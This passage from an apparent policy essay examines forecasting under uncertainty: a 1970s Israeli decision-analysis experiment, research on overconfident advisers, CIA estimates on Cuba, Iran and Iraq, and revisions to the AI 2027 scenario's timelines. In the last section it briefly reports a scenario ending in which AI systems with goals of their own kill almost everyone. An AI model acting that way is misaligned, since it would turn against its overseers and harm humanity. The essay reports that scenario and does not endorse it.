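The report was ready three or four days later and contained fewer than 2,000 words. For 12 of the 22 events, the experts thought it made no difference how the talks ended. Seven depended on whether the talks succeeded but not on why they failed, and only three depended on the reason for failure. The experts thought the main harm from failure would be a higher chance of war, though they didn't rate that chance as high. If the United States blamed Israel, they expected the first major event to be a joint American and Russian call for a peace conference in Geneva. Otherwise they expected a joint Arab and Russian one. Analysts with access to secret intelligence gave much the same answers as everyone else.

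Neither of the senior readers cared much about the probabilities. When the ministry's director-general saw how much failure would raise the chance of war with Syria, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." If such a war had killed as many soldiers as the 1973 war, a rise of ten percentage points would have meant 230 more expected deaths. Alon politely called the probabilities "interesting", but he found the report unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments surprised him and made him think harder about the issues.

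The two men drew different lessons. Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis because its intended users had so little interest in numbers, though he still preferred the short list of events to the usual intelligence essay. Lanir lost faith in the numbers because the experts had found it so hard to judge how likely one event would be if another happened. He was encouraged, though, when the experts told him that the interviews had made them rethink their views.

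When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report about 30 years later, they found that its central judgements were badly wrong. The experts had said that failed talks would make war more likely but wouldn't affect the chance that the Jordanian or Saudi regime would fall, even though a war would obviously have put those regimes at risk. They had apparently judged whether failure would directly cause each event, which is easier than judging how likely the event would be if the talks failed. Their probabilities were also implausibly close to 50%.

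The numbers the director-general ignored deserved little trust, so his reaction doesn't show how officials would treat good ones. The experiment was a single case with two readers, and its designers wrote the account decades later. Still, Alon had asked about the consequences of several outcomes, not which was most likely, and he read and valued a report that covered five. It kept his attention because it was short and he could see where the experts disagreed with him.

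The experts' mistake is easy to repeat with AI. Asked whether a sudden advance in AI would raise youth unemployment, an expert may consider only whether AI would replace junior staff. A full answer would also consider the chance that the advance causes a stock market crash, and how a crash would affect hiring.

### Whether certainty wins clients

Several laboratory experiments support the advisers' fears. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that stocks would rise. One adviser's confidence roughly matched the results, while the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

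In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) let advisers compete for customers. In a press account that appears to describe the same work, reproduced in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers, and they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's guess. More confident advisers sold more advice, so advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. When each buyer had only one adviser and chose whether to buy, the escalation disappeared. Overconfidence still helped advisers sell, but competition made the overconfidence worse.

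Whether false confidence helps an adviser depends on whether clients can check the adviser's accuracy. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) gave 184 participants the same kind of weight-guessing task, with advice from one of four fictional advisers. Two advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and the other two 30%. In each pair, one was right about the first five photographs and the other was wrong by at least 20 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of these guesses, and they gave low credibility ratings to the adviser who was confident and wrong. In a second study, feedback was either missing or costly, and confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were accurate. Participants were also less interested in buying an adviser's performance record when the adviser sounded confident.

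A minister who asks in 2026 about AI in 2030 is like the second group. Feedback on the main question won't arrive for years, and by then the minister may have moved to another post. Consultancies that sell AI forecasts also compete with one another, as the advisers in Radzevick and Moore's study did.

These experiments, however, do not separate how confident an adviser seems from how much uncertainty the advice contains. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event and either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability, or said that one event was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely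 to pick the adviser who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, one exception was that participants disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would replace their own forecast with an adviser's. In all but one of their studies, people were more likely to do so when the adviser added a confidence interval (a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability). The difference wasn't always statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that adding a range doesn't make people less likely to take the advice.

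An adviser can therefore tell a minister firmly that the region will lose between 0 and 80,000 call-centre jobs, with a one in four chance of about 30,000. Unlike "it's hard to say", this is a clear claim about the uncertainty. However, the participants weren't ministers and didn't have to defend a budget in parliament.

Decision-makers who accept a range may still use it poorly. In experiments by the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, policymakers paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals when updating their beliefs, and they gave more weight to good news than to bad. If ministers behave the same way, an adviser who provides a range still has to explain what it means for the decision.

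### Reasons to give one answer

Even if ministers can cope with uncertainty, an organisation may still need one answer. If the labour ministry expects call centres to close in 2029 while the finance ministry is counting on income tax from their workers, at least one budget is wrong. A single official forecast prevents such contradictions. Manski calls this *as-if consensus*, in which everyone agrees to treat one future as true, whatever they privately believe.

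But a government that acts as if it knows the future has no reason to pay for better information about it, and if the forecast fails, all its departments will be wrong together. The two ministries need consistent assumptions, which they can get from several futures as well as from one. If both budgeted under the same three AI trajectories, they would find the conflict under each trajectory.

The Bank of England has moved towards this arrangement. The nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee often disagree, but they have to set one interest rate. For years the Bank published its inflation forecast as a *fan chart*, a band that widens further into the future, which Manski recommends as a good way to show uncertainty. But Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended in his 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting that it drop the fan charts and publish alternative scenarios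 beside the central forecast. In May 2025 the Bank set out two alternative paths next to its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

Manski and Bernanke disagree about how to show uncertainty, but neither thinks a central forecast should stand alone. The rate-setting committee keeps a common reference point and can still discuss what it would do if the economy took another path. Its task is easier than that of a ministry planning for AI, because it can change the interest rate every few weeks and check its forecasts against published inflation figures. A ministry can't easily reverse a five-year contract with training colleges.

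Budgets are harder to write as a set of futures, because a treasury can't transfer "between zero and $400 million". A CBO staff member defended single scores to Manski by pointing out that all accounting systems use single estimates for revenues, costs and assets. Manski accepts the argument when people have to divide or transfer something. For example, the US government allocates seats in the House of Representatives by each state's census count, although everyone knows the counts contain errors.

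But a figure can go into the accounts even if not everyone believes it. Manski cites the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, whose framework allows accountants to report an estimate if they clearly describe it as one and explain its limitations. Suppose that retraining costs $5,000 a worker and the labour ministry uses the call-centre forecast from earlier, with its average of 22,000 lost jobs. The ministry can enter $110 million in its accounts and state beside it that the bill could be zero or $400 million. The average makes sense to enter because averages add up correctly across budget lines. The finance ministry can then decide how large a reserve to hold.

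Ministers also have little time, and preparing for the single most likely future gives them far less to think about. Powell told the committee that his department's intelligence bureau sent him 10 or 15 items on some days, each with a short summary so he could see at once whether it needed his attention. Bobby W. warns that a "laundry list" of scenarios, without relative probabilities or signs to watch for, only adds to policymakers' confusion.

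This shortcut works well only when one future is very likely. Manski gives a formula for the most a planner could lose by using it. Suppose every result has a value from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the probability of the most likely future, *a* the value of the best plan in that future, and *b* the value of the next best plan there. The best plan for that future is worth at least *p* × *a* overall, even if it achieves nothing in any other future. A rival plan is worth at most *p* × *b* + (1 − *p*), even if it turns out perfectly in all the others. So comparing the plans across every future can gain the planner at most (1 − *p*) − *p* × (*a* − *b*).

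If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.5, this gain falls to zero once *p* reaches about 77%, and above that point the minister can safely ignore the other futures. The most likely presidential term in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast had a probability of only 35%. At that level the possible gain is 0.55, more than half the distance between the worst result and the best. This is an upper limit, and the true gain might be small, but the minister can't tell without looking at the other futures. Planning for one future also removes any reason to divide money between plans that suit different futures.

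Lanir and Kahneman's report fits several futures into a few pages. It saved its reader time by separating the events that depended on the negotiations from the 12 that didn't. An adviser could save the labour ministry time in the same way, by listing which of the ministry's costs differ between AI trajectories.

Accountability is a stronger reason to ask for one answer. An adviser who tells a minister that AI progress could slow, continue or speed up can't be wrong, so the minister has no way to tell a good adviser from a bad one. An adviser who predicts that AI will do most office work by 2028 can at least be proved wrong.

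In practice, a yes-or-no prediction is a poor record of an adviser's skill. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe American intelligence agencies as the ball in a game of "accountability ping-pong". Critics faulted the agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later for connecting too much of it when they judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After missing a threat, an agency starts to warn on less evidence, which produces more false alarms. When it is criticized for those, it requires more evidence again and misses more threats. Neither change makes its analysts better at telling real threats from false ones.

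Suppose an analyst has to say which governments are about to collapse. The strength of the warning signs follows a bell curve among stable governments and another of the same width, centred one standard deviation higher, among unstable ones. If the analyst warns whenever the signs pass the midpoint between the two centres, the analyst catches 69% of collapses and gives false alarms for 31% of stable governments. Lowering the threshold to the centre of the stable curve raises these figures to 84% and 50%. A critic who counts only missed collapses would think the analyst had improved, and one who counts only false alarms would think the analyst had got worse, although the analyst's skill hasn't changed.

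Tetlock and Mellers expect this kind of blame to make agencies hide their track records, since a vague record gives critics less to attack. People who know what happened also tend to exaggerate how easy it was to foresee, which makes the blame worse. Powell's promise not to hold his officers accountable for their "most likely" judgement protected them from such blame, but it also removed the supposed advantage of a single answer. In the same testimony, he complained that the agencies rarely went back to check their judgements.

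Tetlock and Mellers propose that agencies measure the accuracy of their forecasts with methods that both political parties accept in advance. These methods should separate estimates of probability from judgements about which errors matter more. The analyst estimates the chance that a government will collapse, and the politician decides how high that chance must be before acting. Over many forecasts, about 70% of the events the analyst gave a 70% chance should happen. A single forecast can't be tested this way, because an adviser who gave a 30% chance to something that happened can reply that 30% is not zero.

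Planners can check a forecast about AI in 2030 only once, and not until then, so advisers would have to build their track record on questions that resolve sooner. For example, they could give probabilities that AI will complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2027, or that a large bank will close its call centres by then. Skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasts several years ahead, but a minister could start checking the advice within about a year, before most of a five-year retraining budget has been spent.

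## Single-outcome estimates in intelligence work

Nobody can check a forecast about AI in 2030 yet, but the United States has declassified many old forecasts about foreign governments and some of the internal inquiries into those that failed. Several of these forecasts were *single-outcome estimates*, which commit to one expected outcome and omit or play down the alternatives.

### How agencies agree on an estimate

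A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed written judgement of the American intelligence agencies on a question such as whether a foreign government will survive. The White House, a government department or Congress can ask for one. Ford (1993), in *Estimative Intelligence*, says the aim is to help policymakers understand the hazards and opportunities facing the country. A Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) is written faster, for more urgent questions.

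In 1962 Sherman Kent headed the CIA board that produced intelligence estimates. Specialists across the government supplied material, the CIA's estimates staff wrote a draft, and agency representatives argued over the wording in a series of meetings. The heads of the agencies, sitting as the United States Intelligence Board, approved the final text. An agency that couldn't accept the wording could record its dissent. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, counted at least eight stages. Because the process aimed at one agreed judgement, a less likely outcome could easily get little space unless someone argued for it.

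Kent sorted the statements in an estimate into three kinds, according to how much anyone could know. Some were plain facts, for example that the Soviet Union had a long-range jet bomber. Others concerned things that somebody knew but the Americans didn't, such as how many of those bombers existed. The rest concerned things that nobody knew, often because nobody had decided them. To illustrate the third kind, Kent suggested asking a friend in 1964 about plans for a 1965 holiday, writing down the answer, and asking again a year later. Statements about the abilities of a laboratory's unreleased AI model are of the second kind, and statements about the abilities of AI in 2030 are of the third.

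### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

Soviet ships began carrying unusual amounts of cargo to Cuba in late July 1962. By late August, CIA analysts had counted about 80 voyages in six weeks. John McCone, the CIA's director, warned President Kennedy's senior advisers that Moscow might install medium-range ballistic missiles, which could reach American cities. On 29 August the State Department asked for an estimate of the build-up. Lehman (1962) reconstructed what happened next in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review from the month after the crisis.

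| Date in 1962 | In Cuba | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Soviet crews are building anti-aircraft missile sites | A U-2 spy plane photographs at least seven of the sites |
| 7–8 September | The first large pieces of ballistic missile equipment probably arrive by ship | McCone, on leave in France, cables a "hunch" that short-range missiles may follow |
| 10 September | Soviet crews extend the air defences | Officials, worried about losing a plane, replace two long flights with four safer ones |
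| 17 September | The first missile convoys probably reach San Cristóbal, in the west | Analysts are finishing the estimate |
| 19 September | Crews prepare the missile sites | The Intelligence Board approves the estimate |
| About 1 October | Construction continues | Analysts mark San Cristóbal as a suspected missile site and ask for photographs |
| 14 October | Crews are still working on the missile sites | A U-2 photographs the missiles |

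The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), known as SNIE 85-3-62, has five main conclusions. The analysts judged that the Soviet Union was mainly trying to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They thought Moscow might be tempted to add more offensive weapons, such as light bombers and submarines. Longer-range missiles or a submarine base would bring "considerable military advantage", and the base was more likely. But either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean that Moscow had become far more willing to take risks. The fifth conclusion is about Latin American reactions.

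The conclusions include no probability for the missiles, although Kent later gave the original wording as "highly unlikely". They also don't identify any observation that would show the judgement to be wrong. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, a cable from the day before approval, summarises the estimate's judgement that missiles were unlikely unless Soviet policy changed radically, and adds that nothing indicated such a change.

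The analysts did consider the outcome that occurred. In passages that Lehman quotes from the body of the estimate, they wrote that Soviet planners had almost certainly thought about basing nuclear weapons in Cuba. They gave a good reason to do it, since missiles there could supplement the small number that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. They wrote that the possibility needed careful examination although it ran against Soviet policy. They then set it aside, reasoning that Moscow would almost certainly expect a dangerous American reaction.

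The estimate failed by playing down an alternative it contained, and a reader with time only for the conclusions would have come away expecting one future. Nobody dissented when it was approved on 19 September, but McCone objected the next day that a Cuban base would strengthen the Soviet bargaining position elsewhere so much that Moscow might take unexpected risks.

In defence of the estimate, Kent wrote that before 19 September analysts had no information that Moscow had decided to send the missiles or was moving them. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports from people in Cuba that could be linked to the missiles. Kent thought at most two or three of these should have made the analysts reconsider, and those arrived too late.

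The analysts also had good reason to distrust such reports. Lehman found 211 reports of missiles or missile-related activity in CIA files from before 1962, all of them false or mistaken. By the time a refugee described a long object on a lorry in September 1962, analysts had checked and rejected many similar stories.

Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on the type of weapons they could see and on Moscow's past behaviour, neither of which was conclusive. The Soviet Union could have installed anti-aircraft missiles either to protect Castro or to hide a nuclear base from spy planes. McCone found the second explanation quite possible, because the defences seemed too extensive and costly to make sense otherwise. Everyone else went by precedent, since as far as the analysts knew, the Soviet Union had never placed nuclear missiles outside its own territory, even among its allies in Eastern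 Europe.

Kent's account also shows a gap in the analysts' reasoning. They believed that Moscow wanted to deter an American attack on Cuba, but they didn't go on to argue that Moscow might strengthen the deterrent with long-range missiles and call them defensive. If they had, this motive would have supported both outcomes.

Lehman thought the analysts also gave too little weight to the speed of the build-up and to signs that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. They were still picturing the slower arms deliveries of earlier years. In August, Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands, an American ally. The risk was far smaller than in Cuba, as Lehman acknowledged, but the patrols weakened the argument that the Soviets would be cautious.

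Kent considered two other ways of writing the estimate and rejected both. Analysts could have only listed what the Soviets might do, which he thought would protect the analysts but not help a planner. Or they could have assumed the worst, which would either lead readers to ignore later warnings or frighten them into a bad decision.

Both objections are fair, but the analysts could have called the defensive explanation the most likely, given missiles a smaller but real chance, and listed what to photograph to find out. Kent came close to this when he suggested that an early October revision might have softened "highly unlikely", noted the new evidence and warned of a possible threat. He doubted that it would have led to urgent action. His board normally reopened an estimate only if the subject was still important and firm new evidence pointed to a significant change, and he didn't think the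 early reports were strong enough.

It's hard to show that the estimate did much harm. Officials had restricted the spy flights nine days before the Intelligence Board approved the estimate, and Lehman found no sign that it held back later decisions. So the estimate is better evidence of how the analysts reasoned than of how one estimate can mislead a government.

Kent concluded that he and his colleagues had missed the missiles because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Khrushchev had to withdraw them within weeks, so in Kent's view the analysts had judged American resolve better than Khrushchev had. But their job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, so they needed to allow for the possibility that he was wrong.

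### The hazards of single-outcome forecasting

In December 1983 the CIA's Senior Review Panel, a group of experienced advisers, sent the agency's director, William Casey, a study of the judgements that preceded major intelligence failures. The panel reported directly to Casey. Four panel members, Willis Armstrong, William Leonhart, William McCaffrey and Herbert Rothenberg, published a version in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, in 1984 as "The Hazards of Single-Outcome Forecasting".

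Armstrong and colleagues examined failures including the split between China and the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union's fast Alfa submarine, Muammar Qadhafi's seizure of power in Libya, the OPEC oil price rise, the Ethiopian revolution, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the fall of the Shah of Iran. Each involved a sharp break with the past and an outcome that at first looked unlikely. Extending existing trends was of little use, and could be worse than useless. They argued that the habit of predicting one outcome strengthened the analysts' bias towards the status quo and the continuation of existing trends.

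The habit of giving single-outcome estimates is hard to break because continuity is often the best single answer. Intelligence scholars tell a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it, and he boasted of having been wrong only twice, in 1914 and 1939.

Forecasting only the most likely outcome each year can leave a government unprepared, even if every forecast is reasonable. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling each year. An analyst who must name one outcome should predict each year that it will survive, and will usually be right. But the chance that it survives seven years in a row is only 0.9^7, or about 48%. To be 90% sure that it will last seven years, the analyst would need to put the yearly risk at about 1.5% or less.

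Armstrong and colleagues wanted estimates to work through alternative outcomes, and Casey made sure that analysts heard about past failures. CIA's *Intelligence Successes and Failures* (1984) describes a six-day course on the subject, whose first 18 students studied Cuba, the 1973 Middle East war and Iran. One of the panel's members lectured on the causes of failure. The list of obstacles included a "prejudice towards" the continuity of trends and towards evidence that confirms what the analyst already thinks. The students also discussed a "paradox of expertise", in which the people who know a country's habits best are worse at anticipating behaviour that breaks them. Another paradox on the syllabus, which applies well to Cuba, was that the more outrageous a risk looks, the less anyone expects it, and so the less risky it is to take.

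### Iran in 1978

In August 1978, as protests against the Shah grew, the CIA drafted an estimate titled *Iran: Continuity Through 1985*, covering roughly the seven years of the calculation above. According to a follow-up memorandum, CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran, in Senior Review Panel Report on Intelligence Judgments* (1984), the drafters avoided serious discussion of any alternative to the Shah's rule. The agencies planned to consider the draft in September but never did, and the CIA formally abandoned it on 1 February 1979, two weeks after the Shah left Iran.

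Analysts had earlier estimated that if the Shah died or was assassinated, the monarchy would survive under his son, his wife, the elite and the army. On 27 September a CIA team briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from a paper that described the opposition as substantial but divided and predicted that the Shah would "probably meet the challenge". The paper didn't mention a possible overthrow or a radical government. The agencies didn't consider that he might fall until late November, and even then they thought a military government was a more likely successor than a radical one backed by the religious opposition.

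Iran is the clearest case of a single-outcome estimate, since analysts left out the alternative rather than just playing it down. But a list of outcomes wouldn't have given them better information. According to the panel's memorandum, American officials depended heavily on long-standing ties with SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, and nobody seems to have analysed the Shah's health, though reports described him as depressed and fatalistic.

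In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis, the political scientist who wrote the CIA's own inquiry into the failure, identified a deeper problem in the analysts' reasoning. They believed that the Shah would use overwhelming force if his throne were really in danger, so they took his restraint as a sign that the danger was small. Only his failure to act until it was too late could disprove this belief, so the growing protests didn't shake it. An adviser who had asked in advance how a doomed Shah would behave might have noticed that he would behave much like a confident one.

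### Iraq in 2002

In September 2002, while Congress was considering war with Iraq, US senators asked the intelligence agencies for an estimate of Iraq's weapons. In about three weeks, the agencies produced an estimate that judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles because Iraq had destroyed them in the early 1990s.

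The question about Iraq differed from the ones about Cuba and Iran because it was mostly about the present, and Iraqi officials already knew the answer. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed, reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor information, serious errors of analysis and a failure to make clear how much their conclusions rested on assumptions. The agencies had seen Saddam Hussein deceive inspectors for years, so when their searches found little, they took this as further evidence of concealment.

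Analysts barely tested the explanation that proved correct: Saddam had given up the weapons but wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to stay unsure. Yet Jervis doubts that a list of alternatives would have changed the main conclusion, because the agencies' inferences were more plausible at the time than the truth, which most people would have found far-fetched. He thinks better analysis would have left the agencies much less certain but probably wouldn't have led them to conclude that the weapons were gone.

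The Iraq estimate did include a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which correctly judged that the evidence didn't show a full effort to rebuild the nuclear programme. So the estimate failed mainly because of overconfidence and thin evidence, and only partly because it left out an alternative.

### Objections to learning from failures

Armstrong and colleagues began with failures and looked for what they shared, so their method can't show how often single-outcome estimates succeed. Kent put production at 50 to 80 estimates a year, or at least a thousand in 20 years. If nearly all of those named one expected outcome, the seven failures above would have done so too, whatever caused them. To show that single-outcome estimates are harmful, someone would have to compare them with estimates that treated several outcomes seriously.

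The agencies rarely gathered the evidence for this. In a review of its post-mortem work, the CIA (1977) noted that only one paper from the responsible unit had examined a success, and that this was also the only paper any senior official had requested. Hindsight also distorts reviews of failures. It leads analysts to overrate their past judgements and critics to underrate them, according to a book on analysts' biases by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence.

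An estimate can also be reasonable and wrong. Jervis separates two meanings of intelligence failure. The estimate may turn out to be wrong, or analysts may do worse than they should have with the information they had. The Cuba estimate clearly failed in the first sense, but Kent denied that it failed in the second. One case can't show whether "highly unlikely" was too strong, and Kent's analysts gave no number that anyone could check across many estimates. Kent argued elsewhere for tying such phrases to numerical odds, against colleagues who disliked the idea.

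The *Future of Analysis*, a later essay for the CIA's journal, argues that Kent's defence would be persuasive if Cuba had been a one-off mistake, but that analysts have had well-known failures in every decade since the Second World War. This answers the claim that nothing was wrong with the method, but it doesn't show that another method would have done better.

Another political scientist, Richard Betts, argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, officials have limited attention, and protecting against one kind of error raises the risk of another. Successful warnings can also look like failures, since an attacker who loses the advantage of surprise may call off the attack. Betts expected reforms to help only a little, and he thought officials would learn to ignore a permanent devil's advocate.

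Measurement has improved since then. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published an analysis of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports, for which analysts had recorded probabilities. The analysts had very good *calibration*, meaning that their stated probabilities closely matched how often the events happened, and very good *discrimination*, meaning that they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Their main error was underconfidence. They reported more uncertainty than their skill justified, especially on harder questions and those more important for policy.

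If war breaks out in two years out of 47, as in the Foreign Office story, a forecaster who gives it a 4% chance every year is almost perfectly calibrated but can't discriminate at all between years of war and years of peace. The Canadian analysts discriminated much better than that, so their accuracy didn't come only from predicting that nothing would change.

This evidence weakens the idea that intelligence forecasting is generally poor. It is less informative about sudden breaks, which are rare by definition and have little effect on an average over 1,514 forecasts. Bobby W. writes that estimates do well when analysts extend existing patterns and badly when events depart from them. A planner could therefore trust Canadian-style probabilities for most questions and still want a separate discussion of the outcomes that would do the most damage.

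### Rules requiring alternatives

American agencies have adopted and dropped the same remedies more than once. Marchio (2026), in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, describes a burst of reform between 1972 and 1976. After the 1973 Middle East war surprised them, the agencies experimented with devil's advocates and began to review the quality of their analysis more systematically. Many of these measures disappeared, and officials rediscovered them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq.

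In 2004 Congress created by law the post of Director of National Intelligence and made the director responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis where appropriate. In 2007 the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, including the analysis of alternatives. Under the 2015 revision, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative explanations or outcomes, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also name signs that would make an alternative seem more or less likely.

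Under this standard, a reviewer would have given Kent's analysts some credit for discussing missiles and a likely motive, but would also have asked why the conclusions listed no signs that the estimate was wrong. If the analysts had listed fresh roadworks, evictions near San Cristóbal and long convoys at night, officials would have had a reason to photograph the area again before October. Bad weather and fear of losing a plane might still have delayed the flights.

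Much less is known about whether the rules improve accuracy. No public comparison of American estimates before and after 2007 seems to exist. Peterson (2009) judged in *US Intelligence Support to Decision Making* that the reforms were useful but couldn't solve problems built into the system. Smith (2007) draws a reason for caution from the Cuba case in *The Perils of Analysis*: Kent's article lists many of the mental traps that analysts now learn about, but knowing about them didn't protect Kent's board.

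A well-known technique called *analysis of competing hypotheses* also did poorly in a test. Analysts using it write down rival explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them, looking for what contradicts each one. In 2018 Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported an experiment comparing intelligence analysts who had recently trained in the method and used it with others from the same cohort who had no training in it and worked as they liked. The untrained analysts' probabilities were slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly and then averaging them across analysts helped much more, cutting the average error by 61%.

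The experiment used an artificial problem whose answer could be calculated, so it doesn't test whether the method helps analysts think of outcomes they would have missed. The experiment does suggest that listing alternatives and estimating their probabilities are separate skills. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) still argues that agencies need to combine forecasting methods with structured techniques like this one.

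### What carries over to AI

Much of what went wrong over Cuba came from trying to infer one leader's thinking. Kent listed the assumptions behind such judgements: the leader is sane, consults advisers, knows the country's interests and is well informed. No equivalent list exists for AI progress, which depends on experiments, chips, money and the choices of many competing companies. Nobody can learn what AI will do in 2030 by stealing a document, because the answer isn't known yet.

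Some of the evidence is hidden, though, such as the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. An adviser who sees only released models can be months behind the newest ones. Similarly, the Intelligence Board approved its judgement two days after the missile equipment had probably reached San Cristóbal. But companies publish a lot, and most are more willing to publicise new abilities than Khrushchev was to reveal the missiles.

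The pull towards continuity carries over to AI, where it takes two forms that lead to different predictions. A labour ministry may extend the present situation and assume that call centres in 2030 will work much as they do now. A forecaster may extend the present trend and assume that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling at the recent rate. Each can therefore regard the other's future as the radical one. If the trend has a 10% chance of breaking in any given year, in either direction, the forecaster is right to expect it to hold next year, but the chance that it breaks at least once over four years is about 34%.

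The analysts of 1962 missed a change in pace as well as policy. They had seen the Soviet Union arm other countries slowly, and they gave too little weight to ships that were arriving much faster. An adviser who plans for AI using a rate of progress measured up to October 2025 could make the same error, since METR estimated that progress at Anthropic a year later was about twice as fast.

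## How one forecast distorts planning for AI

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely read AI forecasts of recent years, tells a detailed story that runs from the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 to an explosion in AI-driven research during 2027. In one ending, companies and governments keep racing, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and people survive. By the authors' count, the website had almost a million visitors within weeks of its launch on 3 April, and US Vice-President JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read the scenario.

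### Why the authors chose 2027

The authors wrote one story because they found most claims about the future of AI frustratingly vague. They wanted numbers and dates that others could criticize, and they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, that people read a story to the end and that a story makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that with infinite time they would have portrayed a range of futures. They settled for two endings, partly so that readers wouldn't think them more certain of disaster than they were.

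The year 2027 came from an early draft, begun in early 2024 when that was Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By February 2025 his median had moved to 2028, but new dates would have meant rewriting much of a nearly finished text. Scott Alexander, who turned the drafts into readable prose, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because it would be "annoying to change". Lifland's median was 2031, and Alexander and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

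So 2027 was the lead author's mode but not the median of any author. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario at the 80th percentile, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. The authors disclosed the difference in the original front-page footnote, writing that their medians were "somewhat longer" and that the story showed "something like our mode" (quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, an online discussion). But the footnote gave no figures, and the authors didn't move the explanation into the foreword until November 2025.

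### From 2027 to 2034 and back

Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in August and to about 2030 in November. Around the end of the year the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, published a new computer model of AI progress, and newspapers reported that the forecasters had retreated.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to TechCentral.ie, the group had moved its forecast for AI that can write code on its own from 2027 to the early 2030s, and its forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

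These comparisons made the mistake described earlier, setting an old modal year against a result based on median inputs. They also mixed up the forecasters. The old date was Kokotajlo's, but the model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default, and Lifland expects slower progress. The AI Futures Project named The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror among the papers that made these errors. It also admitted it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

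The forecasters' medians had still moved later by about two and a half to three and a half years, but a reader of the headlines would have thought the forecast had slipped by seven. The Independent even printed Kokotajlo's explanation that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the group published the scenario.

The medians then moved back the other way.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
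|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-expert AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

An *Automated Coder* is an AI so good that the company owning it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained the April change. New models had kept to the faster trend in METR's measurements, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, also impressed him enough that he lowered the length of task an Automated Coder would need to complete from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this one person's judgement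 about what the milestone requires brings the date forward by about six months on its own.

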